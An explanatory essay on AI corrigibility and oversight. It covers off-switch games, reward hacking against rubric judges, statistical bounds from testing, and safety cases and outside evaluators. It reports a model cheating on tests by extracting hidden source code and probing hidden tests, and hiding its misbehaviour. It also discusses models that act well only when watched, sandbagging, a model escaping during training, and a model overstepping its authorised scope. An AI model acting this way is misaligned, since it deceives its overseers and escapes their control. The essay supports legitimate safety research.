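A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing from a person's veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can make the veto useful. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The payoff is 0 if the robot is switched off.

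Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it suits the person and −20 if it doesn't.

| Chance that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting, because that person blocks only bad plans. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the person sometimes errs, waiting is better only when the robot is uncertain enough, which in this example means it thinks the plan has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is not fully rational.

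A language model can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation, with intents written in plain language and a penalty for taking up the user's time. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong action and 1 for a question, an assistant that is 70 per cent sure of the intent should ask, because acting has an expected penalty of 3. At 95 per cent, the expected penalty of acting is 0.5, so it should act.

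Designers cannot make a system safer just by making it more uncertain about what people want. A robot that is too uncertain cannot pick a useful plan to announce, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss of usefulness grows with the number of available actions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

As the last row of the table shows, a robot can become less deferential as it learns. This is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler passenger switch it off while it is moving. But a robot can also become less deferential because it has grown confident for bad reasons.

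Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses MIRI's objection to the work of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A capable system could avoid being switched off, study people until it had learned all it could, and then act on its conclusions. If it expected this to work better than obeying, it would have a reason to resist immediately. The off-switch paper acknowledges the problem, because its robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision.

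Defenders reply that if the system's possible objectives include the true one and it learns correctly, it will stop deferring only once it knows what people want, so no harm results. The reply is sound, but people most need an off switch when the system has learned the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in specifying the possible rewards can remove the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works.

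Observing a person's actions may also leave their intent ambiguous. If walking to the kitchen is the best first step towards making either tea or coffee, a robot cannot tell from the walk which drink the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that, in such cases, the robot cannot become certain of the goal from the action even if the person acts perfectly. It proposes that the person choose actions that reveal the goal and that the robot expect them to do so.

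*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a robot and a rational person each see only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch.

Designers can choose whether a robot with a faulty model of a person's preferences errs towards obedience or disobedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that learned preferences from a person's orders. It obeyed too little if its model left out something the person cared about, and more if the model included irrelevant features. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose treating early disobedience as a sign that the model is missing something, because a robot using a suitable estimation method should almost always follow its first order. A robot that detects this sign can go back to obeying.

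### Influencing the answer

A system that learns its objective while pursuing it may gain by changing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child scores higher by asking the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 whatever the career.

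The system may also avoid asking. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the program consulted neither and pursued the banker's money. Without their answers, it gave each career half the weight, so it scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the system's actions can change which reward it expects to learn. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the reward depends only on facts outside the system's control. The original assistance game is uninfluenceable because θ is fixed before play begins and the person's actions are only evidence about it. Rigging becomes possible if designers instead let a person's answer define the reward.

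The proposed remedy is to define the objective by what would have happened without the system. A system told to "Maximise the reward that somebody writes in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write the reward itself. Changing the instruction to "Maximise the reward that they would have written if we had never switched you on" removes that incentive, but designers then have to define the counterfactual precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy conflicts with the wish to correct a system later.

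### Comparisons, constitutions and rubrics

Developers of language models now convey their intent mainly through human judgements and written text. In RLHF, people compare answers, and their comparisons are evidence of intent. Ordinary training then maximises the reward model's score as if it were the intent itself, ignoring any uncertainty about what people meant.

Developers also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to provide such a document. These documents can state priorities that would be hard to infer from comparisons. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer complies in order to train a model on them, and that judgement becomes a proxy.

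A *rubric* makes the judgement more specific by listing weighted criteria for each question. Another language model usually acts as the judge, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all criteria. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and warning about side effects, and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that names the drug and the dose but omits the rest should score 0.5. If the judge wrongly accepts the dose alone for the second criterion, the answer scores 0.8.

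Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far training exploits such mistakes. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one, and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three checkers rejected.

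| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's high starting figures partly reflect ordinary mistakes, so the rise in those figures is better evidence of hacking than their level. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

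Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubrics. Graders with a rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without one preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a model could raise its score by adding more.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Models found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear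 in good answers, although six cases are too few to establish a rule. The planted bonuses were also large, so real biases may take longer to exploit.

Researchers have begun to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, which raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates hacking before training and fixes the faults it finds in the rubric.

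These experiments concern rubrics and do not test constitutions directly. They suggest that a strong judge prevents much of the hacking that a weak one allows, but that some of the remaining problem comes from what the rubric omits.

### Disagreement as a safety bound

In the lava example, the plausible objectives agree much more about grass than about lava. A designer can use this difference to set a safety bound by letting the system act alone only if its plan is at least as good as a safe fallback under every plausible objective. Otherwise, it has to stop or ask. Nobody has to list lava as a hazard, and people only need to answer questions about cases that arise where the objectives disagree, instead of supplying in advance all the information a fixed objective would need.

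The designer still has to choose the fallback. If every possible reward gives the starting position a value of zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Staying still suits a robot beside lava but not a car on a motorway. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, comparing plans with the robot's usual behaviour in training worked better than comparing them with the starting position, probably because the test worlds were similar to the training worlds.

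The system must also recognise its own uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested language models that had to place pieces according to a person's instructions. The models asked more questions when they were less sure which piece the person meant, but their uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably.

Developers can apply a similar bound to training by stopping when judges begin to disagree. In the runs with the weak judge, that judge's score kept rising almost to the end, while the three checkers' score peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that takes fewer resources to measure, which is how much a model's answers depend on seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the checkers' score.

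Developers can't rely on disagreement as a warning if all the plausible objectives omit the same thing or all the judges have the same blind spot. The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong awards as the strong one, but they made almost the same kinds of mistake. Adding similar judges may therefore make developers more confident without making the bound much safer.

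## Establishing the limits of general-purpose models

A driverless shuttle's developers can list the roads and weather it will meet and test it in those conditions, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose language model to do. So the model's developers have to infer its limits from a sample of its behaviour, measurements of its abilities, or an argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

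### What a clean record shows

If a model fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

As in the earlier example of the automated vehicle, about 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower. The testers know only that a model with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of tests of this length.

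A few failures raise the bound but don't make it useless.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

If the developers correct the fault behind a single failure and the model then completes the same 3,000 tasks without any failures, this shows that they fixed that fault. The bound still does not fall to 0.1 per cent, because they have now adapted the model to those tasks.

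Repeated tasks can also make a sample look larger than it is. If the 3,000 runs are 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the model either always or never fails on a given task, the testers have only 100 independent results and the bound is 3 per cent.

### When use differs from the tests

The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which they were not. When employees began using a model built for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to persistence, since a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model before restoring limited access.

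If a share u of real use lies outside the tested conditions, the model could in principle fail every time there. With 3,000 clean runs, the overall bound becomes

(1 − u) × 0.1% + u × 100%.

When u is 1 per cent, the bound is 1.1 per cent. Ten times as many runs of the same tests would lower it only to 1.01 per cent, so the developers would gain far more from testing some of the conditions they had left out.

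A failure rate also gives the same weight to a spelling mistake and a deleted database. Severe failures need a much lower bound, and establishing a bound of one in 10 million would take about 30 million runs without a failure. Testers can reach that bound with fewer runs by staging situations in which the failure could happen. Suppose a model gets a chance to delete a customer's database in one task in 10,000. If testers stage 3,000 such chances and the model never deletes the database, the bound is 0.1 per cent per chance, or one in 10 million per task. The per-task bound holds only if the staged chances resemble the real ones and the estimate of how often they arise is right.

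Staged situations may also be easier for a model to recognise as tests. If a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Testers who do not know what share of tests the model recognises cannot calculate a bound. In September, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

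In June, METR (2026) saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, cheat and conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did this, because developers who can catch these faults would probably catch worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose, for example, that before testing, 50 per cent of models misbehave openly, 45 per cent behave well and 5 per cent misbehave only when they expect no one to notice. The tests catch every model in the first group and pass all the others. Among the models that pass, 90 per cent behave well and 10 per cent misbehave when they expect no one to notice. Passing doubles the probability of each, so the tests remove the open failures but don't help to tell the other two groups apart.

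Developers can learn about some of the remaining failures by releasing a model gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI concluded that its experience in July supported this approach. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches before he resigned, disagrees. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. Like Gans's proposal to manage harms afterwards, gradual release suits failures that people can notice and reverse, such as the one in July.

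### Measuring what a model can do

A developer who cannot predict how a model will behave may still be able to show that it lacks the skill to cause a particular disaster. Showing this requires a good measure of skill, but models can game such measures too.

METR usually measures models by their *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a 10-hour horizon might finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

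GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. METR tried three ways of scoring these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
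|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The invented success rates below show how the scoring can make such a difference.

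| Time the task takes a person | Success if cheating fails | Success if cheating counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 85% |
| 16 hours | 40% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 15% | 60% |

Success falls to 50 per cent at about 10 hours in the middle column, but never falls that far in the last. If it kept dropping by 10 percentage points each time the tasks became four times longer, it would reach 50 per cent at 256 hours. That is far beyond the longest task in the test, so the estimate depends on a guess about how success would change on longer tasks. Discarding the runs with cheating doesn't help if they include most of the attempts at long tasks, as happened to METR.

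The usual scoring rule can also underestimate how dangerous a model is. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. The skill needed to extract hidden source code is itself relevant to the risk of cyberattacks. A model could also fail on purpose to look weaker, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI listed this as a subject for research in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

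METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems fair, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and the scores came from the model's own developer.

### Thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Developers use judgements about a model's limits to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment, and call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. Less thorough tests can miss abilities that users later find.

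OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

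Tests often cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on, so the developer has to choose who bears the burden of proof. Suppose using safeguards means a loss of 1, and going without them means an expected loss of 50 if the model is over the threshold. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 2 per cent, and a developer who waited until the tests made this likely would have waited far too long.

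OpenAI faced this decision with Astra, a model it was preparing to release. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* recounts, and it acted without waiting for proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's decision to 7 August and explains that work involving Astra now needed the company's strictest security. By 18 August a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold until engineers could move them to safer systems. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. These pauses were a response to the Hugging Face attack the month before as well as to the threshold.

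OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, but later that month it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because of its behaviour rather than its capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

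A capability threshold would not have caught either fault. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will withdraw a model over its behaviour, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision normal because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favoured withdrawal here. The policy would be harder to follow if customers liked a model that testers distrusted.

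The company hopes to train later models from the same base. A version that passes after repeated retraining will need a new test of whether it stays within its authorised scope, because it may have passed by luck or learned what the earlier tests measure.

#### Since September

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training escaped on 20 September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before the public can use it.

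On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. For a common scale, OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

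perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

One advantage of perplexity is that a model can't score well on it by tampering with a task's files. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If regulators limited perplexity alone, developers would have a reason to seek improvements it doesn't measure, which the proposal's other tests would have to detect. The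 proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### How a safety case works

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to show that the model is safe despite having it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about losing control of AI. It considers capability tests sufficient for existing models, which lack the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, but expects that much more capable models may need different arguments and evidence.

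A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements of a safety case: a claim, which is either true or false; evidence, which establishes facts; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. The claim applies only in a stated context. Here is an invented case for an agent that maintains a company's software.

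| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent deletes customer data in at most 1 task in 100,000 |
| Conditions | One version of the model, routine maintenance, and a permission check on every deletion |
| Argument | The agent can delete data only if it tries to and the check also fails |
| Evidence | No attempts to delete data in 3,000 test tasks, and no failures in 300 tests of the check |

1. By the 3/n rule, the agent tries to delete data in at most 0.1 per cent of tasks.
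2. By the same rule, the check fails at most 1 per cent of the time.
3. If the two are independent, both happen in at most 0.1% × 1%, or 1 task in 100,000.
4. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the reviewers can have at least 90 per cent confidence in both together.

A reviewer can see where to object when the case is written out like this. Step 3 is the weakest, because an agent that tries to delete data may also look for a way past the check. In the worst case, every attempt succeeds and the bound is no better than 1 task in 1,000. The engineers could test the check against an agent that tries to defeat it, or keep the customer data on a system the agent cannot reach.

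If the company gives the agent new tools or a different kind of work, the agent leaves the operating envelope and the case no longer applies. Lee and colleagues point out that this can happen without the company's knowledge. Many businesses build on a model that another company owns and may update without notice. These businesses often can't freeze a certified version the way an aircraft's designers can.

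Lee and colleagues identify two further differences from traditional engineering. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot derive its hazards from a specification. They also often lack a correct answer to check the model's output against, and instead argue that a new system is no worse than the old one. Such comparisons are useful, as the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates, but they don't show that the old system was safe. They can also lower standards over time. If a developer accepts each version that is at most 10 per cent riskier than the last, seven updates can nearly double the risk.

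### Evidence from before the tests

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines include reviewing training data, not rewarding hacks, using the models themselves to test the containment of the training environment, and stating the remaining risks. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

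These are sensible practices, but a safety case also needs an argument that together they make the risk low enough. thezvi calls the list good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines do address one complaint about earlier work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises what it calls alignment safety cases, which researchers and AI companies have developed since 2024. Most of these focus on the decision to release a finished model. According to the paper, they treat a model as safe because its developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

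Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards. They then assess and control the risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and keep revising the safety case until the system goes out of service. For a language model, this might mean changing the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or considering before training whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to read.

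The comparison with aircraft is less convincing for choices whose effects nobody understands. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, but no developer can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's honesty, so developers still have to rely heavily on tests. Knowing how a model was trained does affect how they should interpret those tests. For example, a developer that knows training often rewarded cheating has less reason to trust a clean test record.

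Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some cases are built. One links its evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between, so a reader cannot tell why the chosen tests would be enough. They object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for initial training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's approach runs the same risk unless its later reviews take account of what happened during training.

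### When approval becomes the target

A safety case can become a target like any other measure. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. A team that needs approval to continue an expensive training run has a reason to choose the most favourable tests, define the conditions narrowly and rewrite the argument until the reviewers accept it, and it can do all of this without lying.

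According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt expects safety cases to make developers reason worse and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to safety cases done badly, since a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life. They are right about the method, but that does not mean companies under commercial pressure will follow it.

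OpenAI's guidelines contain some protection. They call for written dissent through a *pre-mortem*, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and each could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would also be accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

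Performance reviews could help or harm, depending on what they reward. A manager rewarded for getting a case approved will want a persuasive document, and one penalised for recorded incidents may want fewer people to report them. A company could instead reward managers for finding faults in their own cases before anyone else does, though they might then spend their time on trivial faults.

Dissent also depends on whether employees feel safe. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage others from speaking about risks. The company replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot judge who is right from these statements, but the dispute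 shows why a veto held only by a company's own managers may not reassure them.

### What outside reviewers can change

Outside reviewers have less reason than a model's developers to want a training run to continue, and they can choose tests that the developers would not. How much this helps depends on what they may see and publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

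New agreements go further. On 16 November, OpenAI signed contracts with four organisations, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning secret work against the developers' intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive for it;
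- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while employees were using them;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim requires evidence from development, which Feakins and colleagues found missing from earlier safety cases. To assess the claim, Apollo will receive training data and versions of models saved during training. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not assess it.

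OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

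Independent reviewers can correct a biased selection of evidence more easily than they can make up for a lack of evidence. They have the same statistical difficulty as the developers in estimating rare failures, and a model that recognises the company's tests may also recognise the reviewers' tests. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, it will have to work out how many of those tasks gave a model both an opportunity and a reason to try.
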